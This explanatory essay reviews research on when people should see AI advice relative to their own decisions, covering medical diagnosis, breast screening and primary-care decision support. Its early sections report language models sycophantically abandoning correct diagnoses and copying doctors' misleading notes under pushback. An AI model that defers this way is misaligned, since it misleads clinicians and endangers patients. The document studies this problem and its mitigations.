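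Expert notes raised the share of lists containing the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points. The gain came partly from better reasoning and partly from copying, but Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell how much each contributed. A program that only repeated the expert's list would have scored 100 percent.

Taken at face value, these averages favour showing the model the doctor's answer. If the right diagnosis is on the doctor's list with probability *p*, showing the list improves the model's accuracy when:

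20.4p > 5.4(1 − p)

This holds whenever *p* is above about 21 percent. But a second opinion should improve the doctor's decision, and a doctor who has listed the right diagnosis gains little from seeing it on another list. She needs the model most when she has missed the diagnosis, and in those cases showing the model her notes can only be expected to hurt. However, the expert notes made all 21 configurations more likely to rank the right diagnosis first, which could help a doctor who had listed it but preferred another.

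Lopez and colleagues also reran the cases from the 70-doctor trial, using GPT-4o and the doctors' real notes. In one case, nine doctors had missed the diagnosis. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 90 percent of its lists when it saw only the case, but in just 2.2 percent when it also saw those doctors' notes. In three other cases, misleading notes made no difference.

### Models that give way and models that don't

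The models differed widely around the 5.4-point average. Lopez and colleagues also had the models choose a final diagnosis and then argued with them, for the right diagnosis when a model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right.

| Model | Change in accuracy with misleading notes (points) | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the right one | Gave up the right diagnosis for a wrong one |
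|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 | 100% | almost 100% |
| Qwen3, no extended reasoning | −11.7 | 94% | 75% |
| Qwen3, extended reasoning | −3.9 | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | −10.4 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 | about 27% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so its agreement was no evidence that an answer was right. More reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. It had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misleading notes barely hurt Gemini 3 Pro's performance at either of its reasoning settings.

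Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the problem remains. *FIGS* (2026) evaluated eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations and found that they were often sycophantic. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often models changed their verdict on short moral dilemmas when a user stated the opposite view. After subtracting the changes that occurred without pushback, the effect was zero for Claude Opus 5, 25.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 38.1 points for GPT-5 mini. These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the figures measure how easily a model changes its verdict, not how often it is wrong.

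Huang and Zhang found that the effect was about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's answers varied from run to run than on those where they never varied. If diagnosis works similarly, a model will copy the doctor most often in the uncertain cases where she most needs another view. Sonnet 5 moved by only 4 points when the user questioned its answer without stating another, so a hospital that wants to know how much a model will copy its doctors should test it with the kind of message they will send.

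### Asking the model to be independent

The easiest remedy is an instruction to the model, but instructions are unreliable. The instruction used in the trial with 70 doctors failed. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy did not improve the accuracy of DeepSeek or Doubao when users stated a false belief. In *FIGS*, a prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy, but most of the models then failed more often to give users validation they deserved, which also makes a second opinion a poor guide.

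Lopez and colleagues had more success with prompts that described the doctor as unreliable. In one, they added a statement to the notes that the doctor was not confident in their reasoning, and in another, they told the model that it was working with an inexperienced clinician. In tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, these prompts recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the gain from expert ones. The models also repeated far fewer mildly and moderately harmful suggestions, but the prompts worked less reliably against the most dangerous ones, which GPT-5 in particular continued to repeat.

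The researchers used the same statement of doubt every time, whether or not the notes were good. Software could instead record the doctor's confidence and pass on her actual rating, but they didn't test that. This approach would give the least protection to a doctor who is confident but wrong.

They also tried running each case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Among suggestions that could cause death, the share that models repeated fell from 32.1 to 5.3 percent. The filter also removed 20.5 percent of the expert's helpful suggestions. A user would notice a smaller improvement, because the 32.1 percent includes suggestions that appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and a user normally sees a single run.

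### Storing the machine's answer first

A more dependable remedy is to get the model's answer before the doctor records hers. The software sends the case to the model when the doctor opens it, stores the reply, and displays it only after she has recorded her own answer, so neither can influence the other's first answer.

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow, in which doctors get the model's list before entering their own reasoning. This keeps the model's answer independent, but doctors who read it straight away may anchor on it. Storing the list unread until the doctors have entered their own reasoning avoids both biases. It also stops a doctor from asking again until the model agrees with her, which could work because the same case can produce different diagnoses on different runs, as Everett and colleagues found.

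The disadvantage is that the model can't use anything the doctor learns after it has run. She may hear no breath sounds on the left side of the patient's chest, which an X-ray and a referral letter don't show. The software could pass on her observations without her conclusions, but the two are hard to separate. A doctor who suspects a collapsed lung listens for missing breath sounds, and the tests she orders may reveal what she thinks. The hospital also has to pay for an analysis of every case, even when the doctor wouldn't have asked for one.

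### Hiding the person's answer

If the model has to answer later, the software can remove the person's tentative decision from what it sends the model. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this idea with 60 everyday disputes, such as roommates arguing over cleaning. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model read both sides and picked one, and both models favoured the side the user claimed as their own. Telling Qwen to ignore whose side was the user's hardly helped, and telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party.

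The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a copy of itself that hadn't been told which side was the user's. The bias fell sharply but didn't disappear. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. The safest design would therefore show the doctor the independent answer directly, not a version rewritten by a model that has seen her view. It also shouldn't rely on the model to hide her view, since in a related test on race and gender bias the models often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender.

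In breast screening, where both readers are human, hiding the first reader's decision can make the second less likely to agree. In England, two readers check each woman's mammograms and further readers settle disagreements, but only some centres hide the first decision from the second reader. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted further tests after a woman's first screening, the second agreed 74.7 percent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 percent if it was hidden, so fewer of these cases went to further readers when the decision was visible.

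Of the women called back for tests, 22.1 percent had cancer when the first reader's decision was hidden from the second reader and 20.6 percent when it was visible. There was no clear difference in the number of cancers found. The comparison is imperfect because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their decision, a difference that hiding the decision can't explain. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study without additional readers, in which hiding the decision raised the share of cancers detected from 76 to 83 percent but led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

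Copying a colleague is sometimes reasonable. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 examinations in Scotland, where second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and the researchers found no harm to the service's results. New readers may also learn from seeing an expert's decision. A language model that receives a diagnosis without knowing who made it can't adjust its deference to that person's experience.

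### Answering first and comparing afterwards

Software can keep some of the benefit of the doctor's knowledge by sending the model two separate requests. It first sends only the case and gets an independent answer. After the doctor has decided, it sends both answers and requests a comparison. Everett and colleagues intended something similar, but their model did both steps after reading a single message.

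The comparison is still open to influence. Lopez and colleagues warn that combining the two views at any step can pull the model towards the doctor's. Storing the model's reasons with its answer may not help much. When Huang and Zhang inserted a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, adding a supporting rationale reduced the effect of the user's contrary opinion by only about 3 percentage points on average. A model that resists influence has the opposite weakness of rejecting valid corrections, and GPT-5 with more reasoning would reject most of those a doctor made.

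The doctor should therefore see the model's independent answer, in its original wording, next to the comparison. If the model first listed a collapsed lung and the comparison supports "no collapse", she can see that the answer changed after the model received her finding, and check whether the comparison gives a reason based on the X-ray. The hospital can use the stored answers to count how often the model drops a correct diagnosis at this step and how often it corrects a wrong one.

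## Which decision-makers the design suits

People keep or change an answer according to how sure they feel, but whether they should change it depends on how likely they are to be right. Deciding before seeing the machine's advice should therefore work well for people who are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and badly for people whose confidence has little to do with their accuracy.

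A switching penalty deters fairly confident people more than unsure ones. The radiologist in the earlier example is right on 60 percent of her hard X-rays and 90 percent of her easy ones, while her software is right on 80 percent of both. With a penalty of 0.3, she switches only when she feels less than 68 percent sure, so her final score depends on how well she knows which X-rays she finds hard.

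| How sure she feels | What she does when the software disagrees | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on hard X-rays, 90% on easy ones | Switches on the hard ones only | 85% |
| 75% on all of them | Never switches | 75% |
| 90% on hard X-rays, 60% on easy ones | Switches on the easy ones only | 70% |

If she feels equally sure about every X-ray, her reluctance to change her first answer keeps her at the 75 percent she would score alone. If she is surest about the difficult X-rays, she scores below 75 percent, whether or not she is reluctant to change her answer.

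### Novices checking moles for cancer

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) studied 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. After learning five warning signs, participants judged whether each of 15 skin images showed cancer or a harmless mole, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the software's answer, which was right on 12 of the 15 images, and gave a final answer and confidence rating. Nobody told them which answers were correct.

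The software agreed with participants in 375 of the 750 cases. Participants changed their answer in 6 of those cases, and in 200 (53 percent) of the 375 cases where the software disagreed. Their confidence rose by an average of 14 points when they kept an answer that the software agreed with. It fell by an average of 2 points when they switched, and by more when they kept an answer that the software contradicted.

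More confident participants switched less, and each additional 10 points of confidence lowered the odds of a switch by about a third. The published counts suggest that this didn't help, because the more confident participants weren't right more often. The counts imply that participants switched in 53 percent of disagreements both when the software was right (154 of 289) and when it was wrong (46 of 86). On one image that the software got wrong, 86 percent of participants gave the right first answer, with an average confidence of 63. On another, 88 percent made the same mistake as the software, with an average confidence of 67.

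The participants' accuracy rose from 53 to 67 percent, but it would have reached 80 percent if they had switched to the software's answer every time they disagreed with it. Cao and colleagues also write that participants switched to wrong advice 73 percent of the time, which doesn't match the counts. The figure does match the share of the software's errors that became final answers, 110 of 150, but in 64 of those cases participants had made the same mistake before they saw any advice.

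The researchers mainly wanted to know whether showing the software's confidence helps. One group saw no confidence figure, and another saw the software's raw confidence as a percentage. A third saw a calibrated percentage, adjusted to match how often the software is right on similar images. The last group saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, such as how many of 72 similar "benign" verdicts would be correct. Only this last group switched more often when the software was more confident. None of the displays clearly reduced switching to wrong advice, though each group had only 18 to 24 chances to make that mistake.

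The frequency display limited false reassurance. When the software made the same mistake as the participant, people who saw no uncertainty information became 13 points more confident on average, while those who saw the frequency became 2.5 points less confident.

### Confident students with wrong answers

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar link between confidence and switching. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel from eight options. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The researchers told the students the system was right about 76 percent of the time.

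The students' first answers were right only 37 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 3.66. When the AI system disagreed, they adopted its answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident and 36 percent when they were most confident. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was right. Students who were confidently wrong were therefore less likely to accept a correction than those who were wrong but unsure.

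Refusing the advice wasn't always a mistake, because going by the reported percentages, the system was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, much less often than the students would have expected. The students ended up with the right answer in 65 percent of those 108 cases and in 34 percent of the cases where the system was wrong. The explanations then increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

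The two experiments had no group that saw the advice from the start, so they can't show that asking for a first answer made confident people more resistant to the advice. They do show that confidence can predict who will switch answers in tasks where confidence is a poor guide to whether switching is the right choice.

Willingness to switch may also differ between professions. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), medical students made a choice, saw AI advice and chose again. Those specialising in surgery changed their choices less often than those in internal medicine. Students who trusted algorithms more were more likely to adopt the advice, so confidence in one's own judgment is only part of the explanation.

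### Learning how good the machine is

In many jobs, people rarely find out who was right, so they have to judge the machine in other ways. One is to notice how often it agrees with them. If the person is right with probability *a*, the machine with probability *b*, and their errors are independent in a task with two options:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

| The person's accuracy | Agreement with an 80% accurate machine | Agreement with a 60% accurate machine |
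|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 70% | 62% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

An expert can tell the two machines apart fairly easily by how often each one agrees with the expert's own decisions. A novice who is only guessing agrees with both equally often, so the comparison teaches the novice nothing about which machine is which.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) propose that people improve on this method by using their own confidence. A person who is 80 percent sure of an answer should think that an adviser who contradicts it has a 20 percent chance of being right. If the person is almost guessing, the disagreement is much weaker evidence against the adviser. Using confidence this way lets people recognise advisers who are better than they are, but only if people tend to be more confident when their own answers are right.

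In the experiments, people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, said which held more, and rated their confidence. They then heard a simulated human adviser's opinion and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 71 percent of the time. In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' judgments were independent of the participants'. More accurate advisers influenced people more, even those who never learned the right answers.

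The second experiment, with another 46 people, removed that independence. One adviser was right only 60 percent of the time but agreed with the participant 80 percent of the time. This adviser was slightly more likely to agree when the participant was wrong than when they were right, so agreement should have made people less confident. Participants who received no feedback rated advisers who often agreed with them as more trustworthy, and rated accurate advisers no higher than inaccurate ones. But how far they moved towards the advice depended on both accuracy and agreement. Participants who heard a tone after each wrong final answer did rate accurate advisers higher, although they still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

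Someone who is often confidently wrong can thus come to ignore the machine in later cases, because they count its correct answers against it. A decide-first design makes it easy to compare the machine's answer with one's own, which has just been recorded, so it suits workplaces where people soon learn which answer was right. For example, a radiologist can correct a bad impression of the software after seeing the next day's CT scan. A recruiter who never learns how rejected applicants would have performed doesn't get that feedback.

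Using AI can also change people's confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who relied more on AI advice gained more confidence in both the AI and themselves, regardless of how confident they were at the start. If their skill hasn't improved too, their confidence becomes a worse guide to when they should switch to the AI's answer.

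### People who ask for advice

When people can ask for advice, their requests give some indication of when they feel unsure. Kokje and colleagues tested this in two experiments, using the same face-matching task and program as in their later test of the disagreement-only display.

In Experiment 1a, 80 people completed half of the trials with the program's verdict on the screen and half with the verdict available at the press of a key. When they had to press the key to see the verdict, they did so on 26.5 percent of trials. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, but it differed greatly between trials with and without a request.

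| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person asked for the verdict | More accurate than with the verdict always shown | Lowest average accuracy, but not clearly different from always showing it |
| Person didn't ask | Less accurate than with the verdict always shown | More accurate than with the verdict always shown |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for advice when they can't decide, and then follow it whether it is right or wrong. The results support this conclusion better for right advice, which accounted for most of the extra agreement. People also chose when to ask, and presumably asked about the harder pairs, so the comparison with trials that always showed the verdict isn't a fair test of the effect of asking.

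In Experiment 1b, the 77 participants always saw the program's verdict. In some blocks, they also saw a score for how similar the two faces were, and in others they had to request it. They asked for the score on 12.6 percent of trials. On those trials, they followed the verdict less often than when they didn't ask. The researchers infer that participants already doubted the verdict when they asked, and that the score didn't reassure them.

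Participants' doubts were slightly informative, since they requested the score on 20 percent of trials where the verdict was wrong and 12 percent of trials where it was right. But the program was usually right, so only about 12 percent of all requests concerned a wrong verdict. The doubters' accuracy therefore suffered on the trials where the program was right.

Neither experiment recorded a first answer or a confidence rating, so "undecided" and "sceptical" are the researchers' interpretations. If they are correct, people who ask for the machine's answer may need a warning that it could be wrong, while people who ask for more detail about an answer already on the screen may need evidence that helps them check it. A single number for similarity evidently wasn't enough for that.

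### Why unsure people have the most to gain and are easily misled

An unsure person is more likely to be wrong, so good advice can correct more mistakes, but that person is also more likely to accept bad advice. For illustration, suppose one person is right 55 percent of the time, another 90 percent, and the machine 80 percent. Assume also that, whether the advice is right or wrong, the first person switches 82 percent of the time, like Cohen's least confident students, and the second 36 percent, like the most confident.

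| In 100 cases | Unsure, right on 55 | Confident, right on 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that the advice corrects | 30 | 3 |
| Right answers abandoned | 9 | 6 |
| Net change | About +20 | About −4 |

The unsure person benefits greatly from the advice overall, even though they abandon 82 percent of their correct answers when the machine disagrees. The confident person abandons only 36 percent of theirs, but would do better if they never switched.

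Deciding first does little to protect unsure people from wrong advice, because their doubt is usually stronger than their reluctance to switch. They may also be bad at spotting wrong advice, since the blurred image or missing knowledge that makes them doubt their own answer also makes the machine's answer hard to check. The machine may be weak on the same cases. The machine's accuracy, or whether it withholds doubtful answers, matters more for these people than whether it waits for them to answer.

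### Skill and experience

Specialists are more likely than novices to be right at first, and they may know what to look for when the machine disagrees. In the dermatology experiments, wrong suggestions lowered laypeople's accuracy but hardly changed physicians', although the two groups did different tasks.

Specialist knowledge doesn't prevent overreliance entirely. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews studies of doctors using AI. In one experiment on automation bias, the accuracy of mammogram readers fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, wrong advice misled even physicians who had received training about AI. Sánchez treats this evidence as preliminary because it comes from single studies or designs with important weaknesses.

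The review also describes two patterns of reliance. In the better one, the doctor forms hypotheses before consulting the system and then treats its output as one more piece of evidence. In the worse one, the output anchors the doctor's judgment. This distinction supports the reasoning behind having doctors decide first, but Sánchez presents the patterns as a framework, not as observed types of doctor.

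Experience doesn't guarantee skill. Kokje and colleagues cite research showing that people who regularly check faces for work are no better at it than anyone else, and that training doesn't help. If experience makes these people more confident but no more accurate, they will reject good advice more often than beginners do.

Skill can also decline. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors examining the bowel without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors may have stayed as confident as they were before. Deciding before they see the AI's advice would make them practise their judgment in every case, but the study didn't test whether that preserves skill.

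Confident novices are the worst match for a decide-first design because they make many mistakes and defend them. Before choosing a design, an employer can check for this problem by having staff judge past cases with known answers and rate their confidence. If staff are right on 90 percent of the cases where they feel 90 percent sure, they have good reason to resist the software's advice on such cases. If they are right on only 60 percent, the design will mostly lead them to keep their mistakes, and they may need feedback on their accuracy before they see any advice.

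### Time pressure

Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making*, tested people under time pressure, showing them an AI recommendation and a short explanation either with the case or after their first answer. Participants prescribed medicines to fictional aliens during a timed "medical shift", using a set of rules for each patient. Most patients had a best medicine, worth one point, and a second-best one, worth half a point. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 30 percent and a wrong one 10 percent.

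| | No AI | Concurrent | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 66 seconds | 53 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Average score | 0.80 | About 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Average score on hard cases | 0.69 | About 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Same choice as the AI when its recommendation wasn't the best | Not applicable | 48% | 14% |

People who decided first never switched to a wrong or second-best recommendation. The 14 percent must therefore be cases where they had already chosen the same medicine. They sometimes switched when the AI recommended the best medicine, which is why their scores rose. On easy cases, deciding first took 8 seconds longer than working without AI and raised scores by only 0.02 points.

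Swaroop and colleagues suggest showing the recommendation immediately on easy cases and after a first answer on hard ones. But the choice between speed and accuracy also depends on what happens to the patients still waiting. At these average speeds, a person who decides first would treat about 16 patients in 20 minutes and earn 14 points, compared with about 23 patients and 18 points in the concurrent design. They would also lose about 4.6 points through inferior prescriptions in the concurrent design, compared with 1.8 when deciding first. Deciding first is the better choice, despite the longer queue, if a lost point does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an earned point does good.

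These were pilot studies with 15 to 20 usable participants each, and the researchers didn't report significance tests. The participants could check a recommendation by following the rules on the screen, whereas a doctor in an emergency department often can't check a diagnosis as directly. Deciding first takes extra time in some tasks but didn't slow down the veterinary radiologists.

Someone in a hurry may also enter a placeholder or the first answer that comes to mind. If a hospital requires doctors to answer before seeing the machine's advice but doesn't allow more time for each case, they could make hasty judgments and then hesitate to change them.

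### People who react too little to new information

Some people change their estimates too little when they receive new evidence, a tendency psychologists call conservatism bias. A person who should raise an estimate from 50 to 90 percent might stop at 70. If the machine then shows 90 and the person gives the advice a weight of 0.3, the final estimate is 76. When such people decide before seeing the advice, they can underreact twice, once to the case and again to the advice.

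Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, tested the order of advice and estimate with 183 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned from 18 examples how ratings of a start-up's leadership, technology, market and competitors related to its chance of success, then estimated that chance for other companies. Without advice, they overestimated the chances of companies with poor prospects and underestimated those of companies with good ones.

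| When people saw the AI's estimate | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Never | 20.7 |
| After a first estimate | 18.6 |
| Together with the company's ratings | 12.7 |

Advice that came with the ratings reduced the error significantly more than advice that came after a first estimate. People who decided first did not have a significantly lower average error than people who received no advice. Joaquin concludes that people who decided first anchored on their own estimate and adjusted it too little.

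However, the experiment couldn't have shown a benefit from resisting advice. Participants heard that the AI was 80 percent accurate, but its estimate was always exactly right. Joaquin measured error as the distance from that estimate, so anyone who copied the AI would have had a perfect score. The result shows that people followed the advice more closely when they saw it together with the case, which helps only if the advice is reliable.

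Earlier research on human advice doesn't consistently find that people follow advice more when they see it sooner. Joaquin describes 2015 studies by Rader and colleagues in which people estimated the ages of strangers in photographs. When the advice was close to what most people would have guessed anyway, those who saw it first gave answers further from it than those who had already made an estimate. This happened mainly when people had little confidence in the advice. Rader and colleagues think that seeing a number first makes people ask whether the answer is higher or lower, which pushes them away from it. When the advice was extreme, people who saw it first stayed closer to it and were less accurate.

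A concurrent design is therefore reasonable for people who underreact to evidence, but only if the machine is known to be accurate and they trust it. If they doubt the machine, showing its estimate earlier may not bring their answers closer to it.

### Choosing the support for each person

If the best design depends on the person and the case, software could choose between designs. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from the results of earlier choices which action to take next. The task was to choose exercises for fictional people.

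The researchers first collected decisions from 142 participants, who were randomly given a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help. From these data, the software learned which kind of support tended to lead to correct decisions, based on the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release about the work, it also used the person's skill at the task.

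In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people made more accurate decisions when the software chose their support to maximise accuracy than with any other support the researchers tested, whether their need for cognition was high or low. Software that tried to maximise learning instead did better than the accuracy-focused version only in the first experiment, and only among people with low need for cognition.

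The experiments can't support the press release's claim that the method improved performance more than any other type of AI support in use today, because they compared it with only a limited set of alternatives. The results are good evidence for adapting support to the person. But none of the four kinds of support required a first answer, so the results don't show whether software can identify which people should decide before seeing advice.

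When help was available only on request, participants with low need for cognition seldom asked for it. Letting users choose whether to get help may therefore fail the people least inclined to work through a problem alone.

A person's confidence about a case would be one of the best guides for software that chooses whether to show advice before or after the person decides. But the person can report that confidence only after forming a view, when it is too late to show the advice first. The software would have to predict it from the person's past answers, the type of case and the time available. It could still use the actual confidence rating to decide what to show next, such as only the answer for someone who is unsure, or the reasons for the disagreement for someone who is confident.

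### The better order under different conditions

The table applies to people who seriously attempt a first answer. "Weak" means the evidence comes from small studies, indirect comparisons or an experiment that could have favoured only one order.

| Condition | Better order | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person is surer when right, and about as accurate as the machine | Decide-first | Weak: follows from the model, but no experiment has compared the orders by how well confidence tracks accuracy |
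| The person is often confidently wrong, and the machine is much more accurate | Concurrent | Weak: confident people switch less, but the studies that measured this didn't compare orders |
| The person is unsure, and the machine is much more accurate | Little difference expected | Weak: follows from the model and from high switching rates among unsure people |
| The person is unsure, and the machine is often wrong | Neither protects well; withhold doubtful advice | Weak for the order; moderate for withholding, which reduced some errors but not others |
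| The person is skilled and can check the advice | Decide-first | Weak: specialists resist wrong advice better in some studies, but the tasks differ |
| The person soon learns which answers were right | Decide-first becomes safer | Weak: one laboratory experiment with simulated human advisers |
| The case is hard and there is time to think | Decide-first | Weak: promising pilot studies with few participants |
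| Many cases are waiting and mistakes do little harm | Concurrent | Weak: the same pilot studies, and the time saved varies by task |
| The person reacts too little to evidence, and the machine is reliable | Concurrent | Weak: a clear difference in one experiment, but its advice was always right |
| People and cases vary widely | Choose the support case by case | Moderate for adapting support, from two experiments; none for adapting the order |

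## Systems that check a finished decision

Most of the experiments above lasted an hour or two, and nothing serious depended on the answers. Some organisations use decide-first designs in ordinary work, where a decision can affect someone's health, career or freedom. The table describes four examples. The last involves no machine advice, but forensic scientists have proposed detailed rules for when an examiner may change a first answer.

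| Setting | First decision | What sets off the next step | What the person then sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening in Germany | A radiologist calls a mammogram normal | The software rates the same mammogram as highly suspicious | A warning, with the suspicious area marked |
| Primary care in Kenya | A clinician fills in part of a patient's record | The clinician moves on to another part | A green tick, a yellow bell or a red alert |
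| Peer review for a conference | A reviewer submits a review | An hour passes | Comments on vague, mistaken or rude passages |
| Fingerprint comparison | An examiner marks the details of a print from a crime scene | The examiner finishes marking | The suspect's print |

### Breast screening

Radiologists began using software to check their initial readings in the late 1990s. With computer-aided detection, a radiologist reads a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) unaided, then turns on the software's marks for possible cancers and looks again. The early programs put most of their marks on healthy tissue, so radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of them, and the benefit in everyday practice was disappointing.

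Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a newer system. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, and if either found them suspicious, a consensus meeting decided whether to recall her for more tests. For each examination, radiologists could choose between their usual software and a viewer with AI from Vara, a company whose staff included some of the study's authors.

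The viewer includes a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the mammograms without any marks. If she calls them normal but the software rates them as highly suspicious, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked, and she has to accept or reject it. This disagreement-only display works in one direction, because the software never warns her that something she found suspicious is probably harmless.

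| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 260,739 |
| Software rated the examination as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw a warning | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48 percent of the warnings, and about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted warning, 38 percent had cancer, compared with about 15 percent of all recalled women in the AI group. The radiologists and those at the consensus meetings were therefore good at picking out the warnings worth pursuing. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected pointed to real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

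The paper's claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed may be too strong. A warning appears when one radiologist calls a mammogram normal, but the other radiologist could still have sent the case to the consensus meeting. The totals don't show how often that would have happened.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates were about the same. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the difference. But ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts, made up 0.6 per 1,000 of the increase. Some of these cases would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them isn't purely a benefit.

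The adjustment matters a great deal here because radiologists chose when to use the AI. The software tagged 59 percent of the examinations in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in the worklist before opening the images. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then returned to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features such as enlarging all four images at once. That left more of the cancers in the control group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

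The "normal" tag gives the software's advice before the radiologist decides, so PRAIM tested two orders at once. The radiologist's first reading also wasn't fully independent, since she could infer from a missing tag that the software had not classed the case as normal. This was only a weak hint, because the software rated fewer than 4 percent of the untagged examinations as highly suspicious.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which two radiologists read the mammograms as usual, then software acts as an additional reader and flags cases for further review. No one is asked to change their mind, and if a different radiologist does the review, they have no earlier answer to defend. The process also found additional cancers.

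### Primary care

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's program AI Consult, which checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. When the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The clinician then sees a green tick if there are no concerns, or a yellow bell for a moderate concern, which they can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until they acknowledge it, but they can still leave the entry unchanged.

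Penda needed several attempts to find the right moment for the check. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda therefore moved the check to the moment the clinician leaves each field. It also had to coach clinicians who wrote up their visits later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. Penda didn't measure the clinicians' discomfort, but its experience suggests that people find it harder to change a decision once they have told someone else about it.

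Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the software, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those without it. The published figures imply that about 49 percent of visits with AI Consult had a treatment error, compared with about 57 percent without it. Doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the absolute rates are less certain than the difference between the groups.

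The software also ran in the background for the other clinicians without showing them anything, so the researchers could count the red alerts these clinicians would have seen.

| Share of visits | AI Consult visible | AI Consult hidden |
|---|---|---|
| At least one red alert at the first check, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| At least one red alert at the first check, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
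| At least one red alert still unresolved after the visit, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| At least one red alert still unresolved after the visit, end of study | 20% | 40% |

At first, clinicians who could see the red alerts left about as many unresolved as clinicians who couldn't, although Penda considered the alerts generally sound. Penda then made the software faster, asked respected colleagues to promote it, coached individuals, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 percent in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13 percent afterwards.

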